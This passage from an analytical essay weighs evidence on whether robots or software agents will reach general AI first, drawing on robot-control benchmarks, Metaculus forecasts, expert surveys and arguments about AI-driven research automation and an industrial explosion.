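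Playground also says that relative robot capabilities rose more than ninefold in those three months. This figure refers to the odds of beating π0, Physical Intelligence's 2024 model, and those odds reached 104 to 1. In terms of comparisons won, the increase was from about 92 percent to 99 percent. A plainer measure is the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time, which rose from 25 to 43 percent on five benchmarks. That is fast progress by the standards of robotics, but most of the tasks remain unsolved. Playground sells evaluations, so it benefits from interest in the subject.

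### The laundry stays on the floor

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested nine language models on controlling a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. The models wrote code to direct the robot, and a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model practiced each of ten household and industrial tasks five times and could keep only the notes and programs it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

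GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100, including partial credit, and completed 61 of its 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 was second with 57.5. The original GPT-6 Astra, released less than three months before its successor, scored 46.1. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. GPT-6.2 Astra also had a perfect record at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor.

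No model got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models together put five dishes in the rack. Laurente-Ticong reports that grasping was a persistent problem. Whenever a robot put a box on a shelf, it had squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. In a separate test with a breakable dish, seven models broke it at least once, although they had all been told it was fragile.

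A system that can do a great deal of office work but can't load a dishwasher now exists. The simulated hands, or the way the simulator models contact between fingers and objects, may cause part of the difficulty. Researchers could test this by having people operate the same robot through the same controls, as they did for Butter-Bench.

### Models that write the robot's software

A language model can write a program or train a policy to control the robot, instead of moving it directly. The program or policy then runs as fast as the robot requires. This avoids the problem of speed and uses what software agents do best.

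In August 2025, Anthropic asked two teams of employees, none of them roboticists, to get a commercial robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Only one team had access to Claude Opus 4.1. The model could not do the work alone at that time and got stuck on connecting to the robot.

In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human team. A researcher plugged in a laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands. Both human teams had finished four of these tasks, in 361 minutes without Claude and 181 minutes with it. Opus 4.7 took just under 10 minutes on average. Its program was about a tenth as long as the Claude-assisted team's.

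Opus 4.7 didn't fetch the ball, however. Its program got the robot dog behind the ball and knocked it toward the starting point, but with too little control to bring it back. The employees' programs had also failed at this. With a hand controller and some practice, people could nudge the ball back because they saw it roll off course and corrected their next push. An experienced roboticist at Anthropic successfully programmed the whole task. Opus 4.7 was therefore far better than a beginner at connecting sensors and writing code, but no better at reacting quickly to a moving object.

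Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, took the idea further. ENPIRE is a harness from Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley that lets coding agents run experiments on real robots, with eight two-armed stations and one agent for each. Ken Goldberg, who estimated the 100,000-year data gap, is one of the researchers. The work has two stages:

1. With human help, an agent writes software that recognizes success and puts the objects back afterward. People supply a few minutes of recordings of successes and failures. For pushing a pin into a hole, the resulting check combines the camera image, the height of the gripper and an estimate of the force.
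2. The agent then works without help. It reads research papers, changes the robot's program or training method, runs the robot, studies the recordings of what went wrong and tries again. The agents share their code, so one can copy another's success.

The first stage gives a robot two of the advantages that made software agents easy to train: an automatic check and a fresh start after each attempt. The agents then produced policies that succeeded 99 percent of the time at jobs such as inserting pins and cutting a cable tie, but "success" allowed eight retries. If each try were independent, a robot that succeeded on about 40 percent of tries would reach 99 percent on this measure. Xiao and colleagues defend the choice by rightly pointing out that a robot that notices a failure and recovers is useful, but the retries make the result hard to compare with success rates on a single attempt.

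In ENPIRE, all three coding agents learned to push a T-shaped block into position in simulation. Two failed with a real block, because friction and the block's motion varied from one attempt to the next.

Extra robots helped less than extra computers usually do. Going from one robot to eight cut the time for the T-shaped block from about five hours to two, so the fleet used 16 robot-hours to do what a single robot did in five. The agents spent more of their time reading each other's work, which left the robots idle. A few hours is still far less than the two months that Google's arms spent learning to grasp, but the agents could choose among methods that people had developed in the meantime, and each job was narrow.

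### OpenAI returns to robotics

OpenAI closed its robotics team four years before it began to rebuild it in late 2024, when it hired Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led work on augmented-reality glasses at Meta. In January 2026 Business Insider reported that the company had a laboratory in San Francisco where about 100 people operated robot arms to record household tasks. After Astra's release, Thijs Simonian, an OpenAI robotics employee, connected it to a cheap robot arm with a set of brushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Understanding Robots called the fifth version astonishingly good.

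OpenAI's history follows the order that Sutskever described in 2016, software first and robots afterward. It also makes Astra's results harder to interpret. The Hindustan Times says that Astra was not designed to interact with the physical world, but OpenAI had been making robot recordings for some time, and a model can learn from them without being designed for robots. If Astra's training data included these recordings, its jump from 5 to 95 percent on the block task came partly from robot data rather than from text, images and computer work alone.

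Some evidence supports the second explanation. Astra was also much better than earlier models at building 3D designs on a computer, which requires a similar grasp of positions and angles. People have had it slice cucumbers and drive a car around a parking lot, and its training is unlikely to have covered all of these tasks. Anthropic says the progress in Project Fetch did not come from any special effort to make its models better at robotics. None of this settles the matter for Astra, but OpenAI could do so by training a smaller model twice, with and without robot recordings, and publishing both versions' scores on the same robot arm.

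### A body added after training

The strict necessity claim implies that a system that learned without a body lacks something that a body can't supply later. These experiments are some evidence against that claim, since general-purpose models acquired usable control of an arm within a year or so, apparently with little or no physical practice. They don't refute it, because people still dispute whether any of these models has general intelligence. The laundry and puzzle piece examples both support a milder version, that skilled handling requires physical experience.

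The best evidence that verbal knowledge isn't enough comes from Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*. They tested five Claude models on six everyday situations, first with written questions and then by having them control a simulated robot. The models nearly always chose well in writing, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke failures, so we can infer little from the rate about ordinary use. Still, a model can correctly answer in writing that toddlers shouldn't have knives and fail to recognize that it is handing one over. Better vision might close that gap without any physical experience, as the red X did for the arm.

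The results support the pressure argument's premise but weaken its conclusion. On RoboDojo, the specialized models couldn't handle tasks that depended on meaning, despite all their robot data, while a general-purpose model could. We should expect this if varied physical work requires general competence. But that competence came from a company training models on text and software, and roboticists then used it, as SayCan and Waymo had done before.

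If robots get their general abilities from software agents, they can't easily reach AGI first. They may not be far behind, though, because improvements in the language model now reach the robot within weeks, at very little cost to the robot's developer. Specialized models could still regain the lead if, as Florence hopes, they learn things from physical data that models don't learn from text.

Researchers have not yet measured several things that would settle the question. In most of these tests, the objects stayed still while the model was thinking. The beach ball was an exception, and the model failed. The tests also provided little evidence about touch. ENPIRE's agents found that readings from the gripper's motors, a crude substitute for touch, were crucial for detecting a slip. But Scientific American reports that a robot has put a key in a lock using vision, without sensing force. In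 September 2025, Benjie Holson, a roboticist at Brooks's company, Robust.AI, had listed opening a door with a key among his hardest challenges and expected robots to need years to do it.

The largest gap is in evidence of reliability over months. Nineteen successes with a block, or 61 in a simulated house, don't show whether a robot would fail once a day or once a year. Epoch AI found that robots that navigate, such as delivery robots, are already in commercial use, while most tasks that involve handling objects remain largely in the laboratory. A roboticist told ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck* that even a finished general-purpose robot brain would be only about 20 percent of the way to making a practical difference. An obvious experiment would be to leave one robot, running one unchanged model, in a working kitchen for six months and publish a record of every time a person had to step in.

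## Forecasts of which comes first

Two AGI questions on Metaculus, where anyone can register a prediction, come closest to a public forecast of whether robots or software agents will get there first. One is about the first "weakly general" AI system, and the other is about the first "general AI system", which must also be able to assemble a model car. Each has over 1,800 forecasters.

### What the two Metaculus questions require

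The Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) originally had a bolder title, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. It uses four tasks that a typical college graduate can do easily. A later question is harder in every respect.

| | Weakly general system | First general system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
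| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on Winograd schemas and reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics | Average 90% on a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects |
| Computer skills | Explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Physical work | None | Assemble a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people |

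A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." A machine has to work out that "it" means the trophy.

Both questions require a single unified system that can, for example, explain its answer to a test question or name the car's parts as it builds. A chatbot and a car-building machine packaged together would not qualify. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the harder question on a betting site, lists three ways to settle it: a demonstration of the system, a credible statement from its developers that it meets the criteria, or a vote by a committee of the question's author and two AI experts. Manifold's version also requires at least 75 percent in every subject of the multiple-choice test, a condition missing from the February 2026 wording in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*.

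A robot that built the model car once and failed the next nine times would still meet the question's requirement, so meeting it would be weak evidence of the reliability that customers need. The task does require fine work with small parts, which language models have done poorly when controlling robots.

### How the dates have moved

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported the medians in 2023. Later figures come from Metaculus itself.

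| Date of forecast | Weakly general system | First general system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | 5 years 9 months |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | — | — |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| February 2026 | — | April 2033 | — |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4 years 8 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

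The 2023 forecast for a weakly general system has already failed, or at least the question remains unresolved. In the 11 months to June 2026, Metaculus forecasters moved their median date for such a system almost 14 months later, so the expected wait grew. Between June and October, they moved it nearly ten months earlier and moved the median for the harder question more than two years earlier. GPT-6 Astra came out during those months, and its results with robot arms may have contributed to the larger shift, but the medians don't show why forecasters changed their estimates.

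Forecasters remain very unsure. In October 2026, the middle half of their probability for the harder question ran from March 2028 to October 2036. For the weakly general system, it ran from September 23, 2026 to November 2029, so they gave about a one-in-four chance that the system was already public. This is possible because the official date is when someone first describes the system, even if the judges accept it later.

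### Why the gap doesn't measure robotics

It is tempting to conclude that forecasters expect robotics to add three years. But a system satisfies a question only when it meets the last of the criteria, so the date for the harder question is

T = max(T_conversation, T_test, T_programming, T_car)

Suppose a weakly general system arrives in 2027, a machine passes the two-hour Turing test in 2029, and a robot builds the car in 2030. The car would account for only one year of the three-year gap. If the Turing test came last, the car would account for none of it. The multiple-choice test is unlikely to cause delay, since leading models had scored above 90 percent on it by the end of 2024.

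The easier question also has conditions that could delay it for reasons unrelated to robots or general intelligence. The Loebner contest last took place in 2019, and nobody had won its silver prize by then. The system must have trained on fewer than ten SAT exams, which is hard for a model trained on much of the internet. Somebody also has to test it on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Any delay from these conditions makes the gap smaller.

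Using the pair to decide the order has another problem. A system that could pass the harder question could probably pass most of the easier one, so the harder question's median can hardly be earlier. Someone who thinks that work on robots will produce AGI can express that view in these forecasts only by giving two dates close together. Metaculus could isolate the effect of robotics by asking the same people to answer the harder question both with and without the model car.

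### A survey that leaves out physical work

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a much stricter definition of AGI, but excluded physical work. In every primarily non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. The institute surveyed a standing panel between April 20 and May 11, 2026.

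The panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed, and the year in which they would expect that agreement if it happened. The median expert gave a probability of 80 percent and a median year of 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. The median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, gave the same probability and a median year of 2047.

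News reports of such surveys often leave out the condition, which matters here. A 50 percent chance of AGI by 2050 if it comes this century, combined with an 80 percent chance that it does, makes about 40 percent. The median expert's answers therefore imply that AGI becomes more likely than not only in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the two medians may come from different people.)

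About six weeks after the survey closed, the median on Metaculus for a system that could also build a model car was February 2033. The institute's definition left out physical work but didn't produce an earlier date, because it required beating top professionals in every office job, which is far harder than passing a few tests once. The two groups of forecasters also differ, so the definitions don't explain the entire 17-year gap.

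The experts may be too cautious about software. METR's 80 percent time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and they expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR credited Claude Mythos Preview with 3 hours and 6 minutes.

### Software that automates AI research

Most people who expect software first have a more specific reason than recent benchmark results. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so software agents could take it over without a body:

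1. Agents do the programming for AI developers, and later choose and run the experiments too.
2. Developers run thousands of copies of the best agent, so research speeds up.
3. The research produces better agents, which do better research, until AI can match people at all work on a computer.
4. These systems then design robots, train the policies that control them and plan the factories that make them.

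If this happens, AGI comes before capable robots and helps create them. A company trying to reach AGI through robots would have to succeed before the first three steps were complete, while still waiting for motors, hands and recordings.

The third step might not keep going, because new ideas get harder to find. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the crucial question is whether doubling the research effort on algorithms, with the same number of chips, at least doubles their quality. Call the number of doublings in quality r. In a simple model where the amount of digital research labor rises in proportion to the quality of the algorithms, each doubling takes

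2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the last. Starting at six months, the tenth would take about two. If r is 0.8, each takes 19 percent longer, and the tenth would take over two years. A small difference in r therefore decides whether progress explodes or slows down. 80,000 Hours says that estimates from past research leave a good chance that r is above one, though it could be lower. Past research was done by people, and digital researchers who all have to share the same chips for their experiments might get less out of each doubling.

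The best-known version of this argument is *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. In the scenario, AI automates programming and then AI research during 2027, and robots follow in large numbers once superhuman AI can design them and organize their production. The group moved its dates later at the end of 2025, then earlier in the spring of 2026. Its first milestone is an AI that could replace an AI company's entire programming staff, so the group could be right about that date even if robots still couldn't do basic household chores.

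AI companies have an interest in predicting that models will improve their successors, because that prospect gives investors a reason to fund the companies now. Sam Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI would have a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. The nonprofits don't sell AI, but they have built much of their work around the possibility of very rapid change.

### From software to robot factories

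*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes what might happen in the fourth step, in three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. For instance, an AI could watch through a camera on a mechanic's headset and say which bolt to loosen next. Davidson and Hadshar argue that this could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. That is an extraordinary claim, since a tenfold increase takes about 116 years at 2 percent annual growth. To achieve it, most workers would need far more machinery as well as better instructions.

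In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and the factories and robots can build copies of themselves. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with current physical technology, the factories and robots could copy themselves about once a year. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things to a precise design. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week.

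Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar estimate for the second stage from data on American industry. His method, as Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* explains, uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. From these he can estimate how quickly the economy could reproduce its own equipment if labor were free. If a dollar's worth of equipment produces q dollars' worth of new equipment a year, after replacing what wears out, the stock doubles every

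ln 2 / q

years. To double every year, each dollar of equipment has to produce about 69 cents of additional equipment annually. An economy that grows at 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double.

Binder's estimate assumes that machines can already do all the work. It doesn't cover the time between an AI that does office work and a robot that can do everything a factory needs, which is the period that matters for which comes first. It does suggest how quickly robots could multiply afterward. At one doubling a year, 100,000 fully capable robots would become a billion in about 13 years. Metaculus's harder question, by contrast, requires one robot to succeed once.

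Davidson and MacAskill also think the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. This makes sense, because a factory can build another factory without new ideas, while researchers have to keep finding them. It could greatly affect which country ends up with the most robots. They discuss whether an authoritarian state might lose the race to AGI and still come to dominate industry. But this doesn't mean robots will reach AGI first, since factories can run themselves only after somebody has built machines able to run them.

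### How long robots would take to follow

Brooks objects that supply chains, deployment and customer support each take enormous effort, though people expect them to grow by themselves once a technology works. He describes a Waymo ride that left him somewhere other than his house, even after more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support. He thinks making a product work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

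Some of that effort takes calendar time, no matter how clever the planner is. Tesla broke ground on its Shanghai car factory in January 2019 and delivered the first cars at the end of December, which was exceptionally fast. An economy that doubled every year would have to build at about that pace everywhere, including mines and power stations that now take much longer. Binder responds in the Forethought interview that a fast-growing economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure. He also argues that scarce raw materials wouldn't make such growth impossible, and that countries that chose to grow slowly would come under pressure from those that didn't.

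Safety testing is harder to speed up. To show with 95 percent confidence that a robot causes less than one serious accident per million hours, a company has to log about three million hours of operation without one. A thousand robots working day and night would take 125 days. An AI could design a better test or rule out many faults in simulation, but only more robots could log the hours faster. A major change to the software might mean starting again.

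These objections count against a rapid industrial explosion, but they also make it more likely that software comes first. If physical work has delays that intelligence can't remove, a company pursuing AGI through robots faces all of them from the start, while a software developer faces them only when it wants its system to move things. The objections would favor robots only if AI research needed a lot of physical experience.

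### The case for robots first

In March 2026 Elon Musk wrote that Tesla would be one of the companies to make AGI, and probably the first to make it in a humanoid form that can shape physical matter. This isn't a forecast that robots will reach AGI first. If Tesla is only "one of the companies", others could get there earlier, and the second part compares Tesla only with other makers of embodied AGI. Both parts could still be true if OpenAI announced an undisputed AGI tomorrow and Tesla built a humanoid with the same abilities five years later.

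Musk didn't say what the robot would have to do, so it is also unclear what would prove him wrong. He has a large financial interest in the answer. The pay package that Tesla's shareholders approved in November 2025 has delivering a million robots as one of its goals, and much of the company's value depends on what investors expect of Optimus. His missed forecast for self-driving cars is another reason for caution.

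Musk also has an interest in the software route through xAI, which develops the language model Grok. Epoch AI reports that he has described Grok as the future "orchestration layer" for Optimus, the part that decides what the robot should do. If Tesla follows that plan, a humanoid might be the first machine to meet a definition of AGI that includes physical work, but its general intelligence would come from a software model.

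Bernt Børnich, who runs the humanoid maker 1X, argues that AI has to live and learn among people in a physical body to become truly intelligent, because homes offer a variety of experience that a laboratory can't. His company sells a $20,000 home robot that would collect this experience, so he has a commercial interest in the argument, though it could still be right. A fair test would be to train the same model with and without recordings from thousands of homes and see whether the recordings improved its performance on tasks unrelated to housework, such as planning a project or understanding a contract.

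Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, is probably the most prominent promoter of "physical AI", his term for AI that understands and acts in the physical world. Yet in his presentations he has shown it coming after software agents. Nvidia sells chips for both, so it stands to make money in either order.
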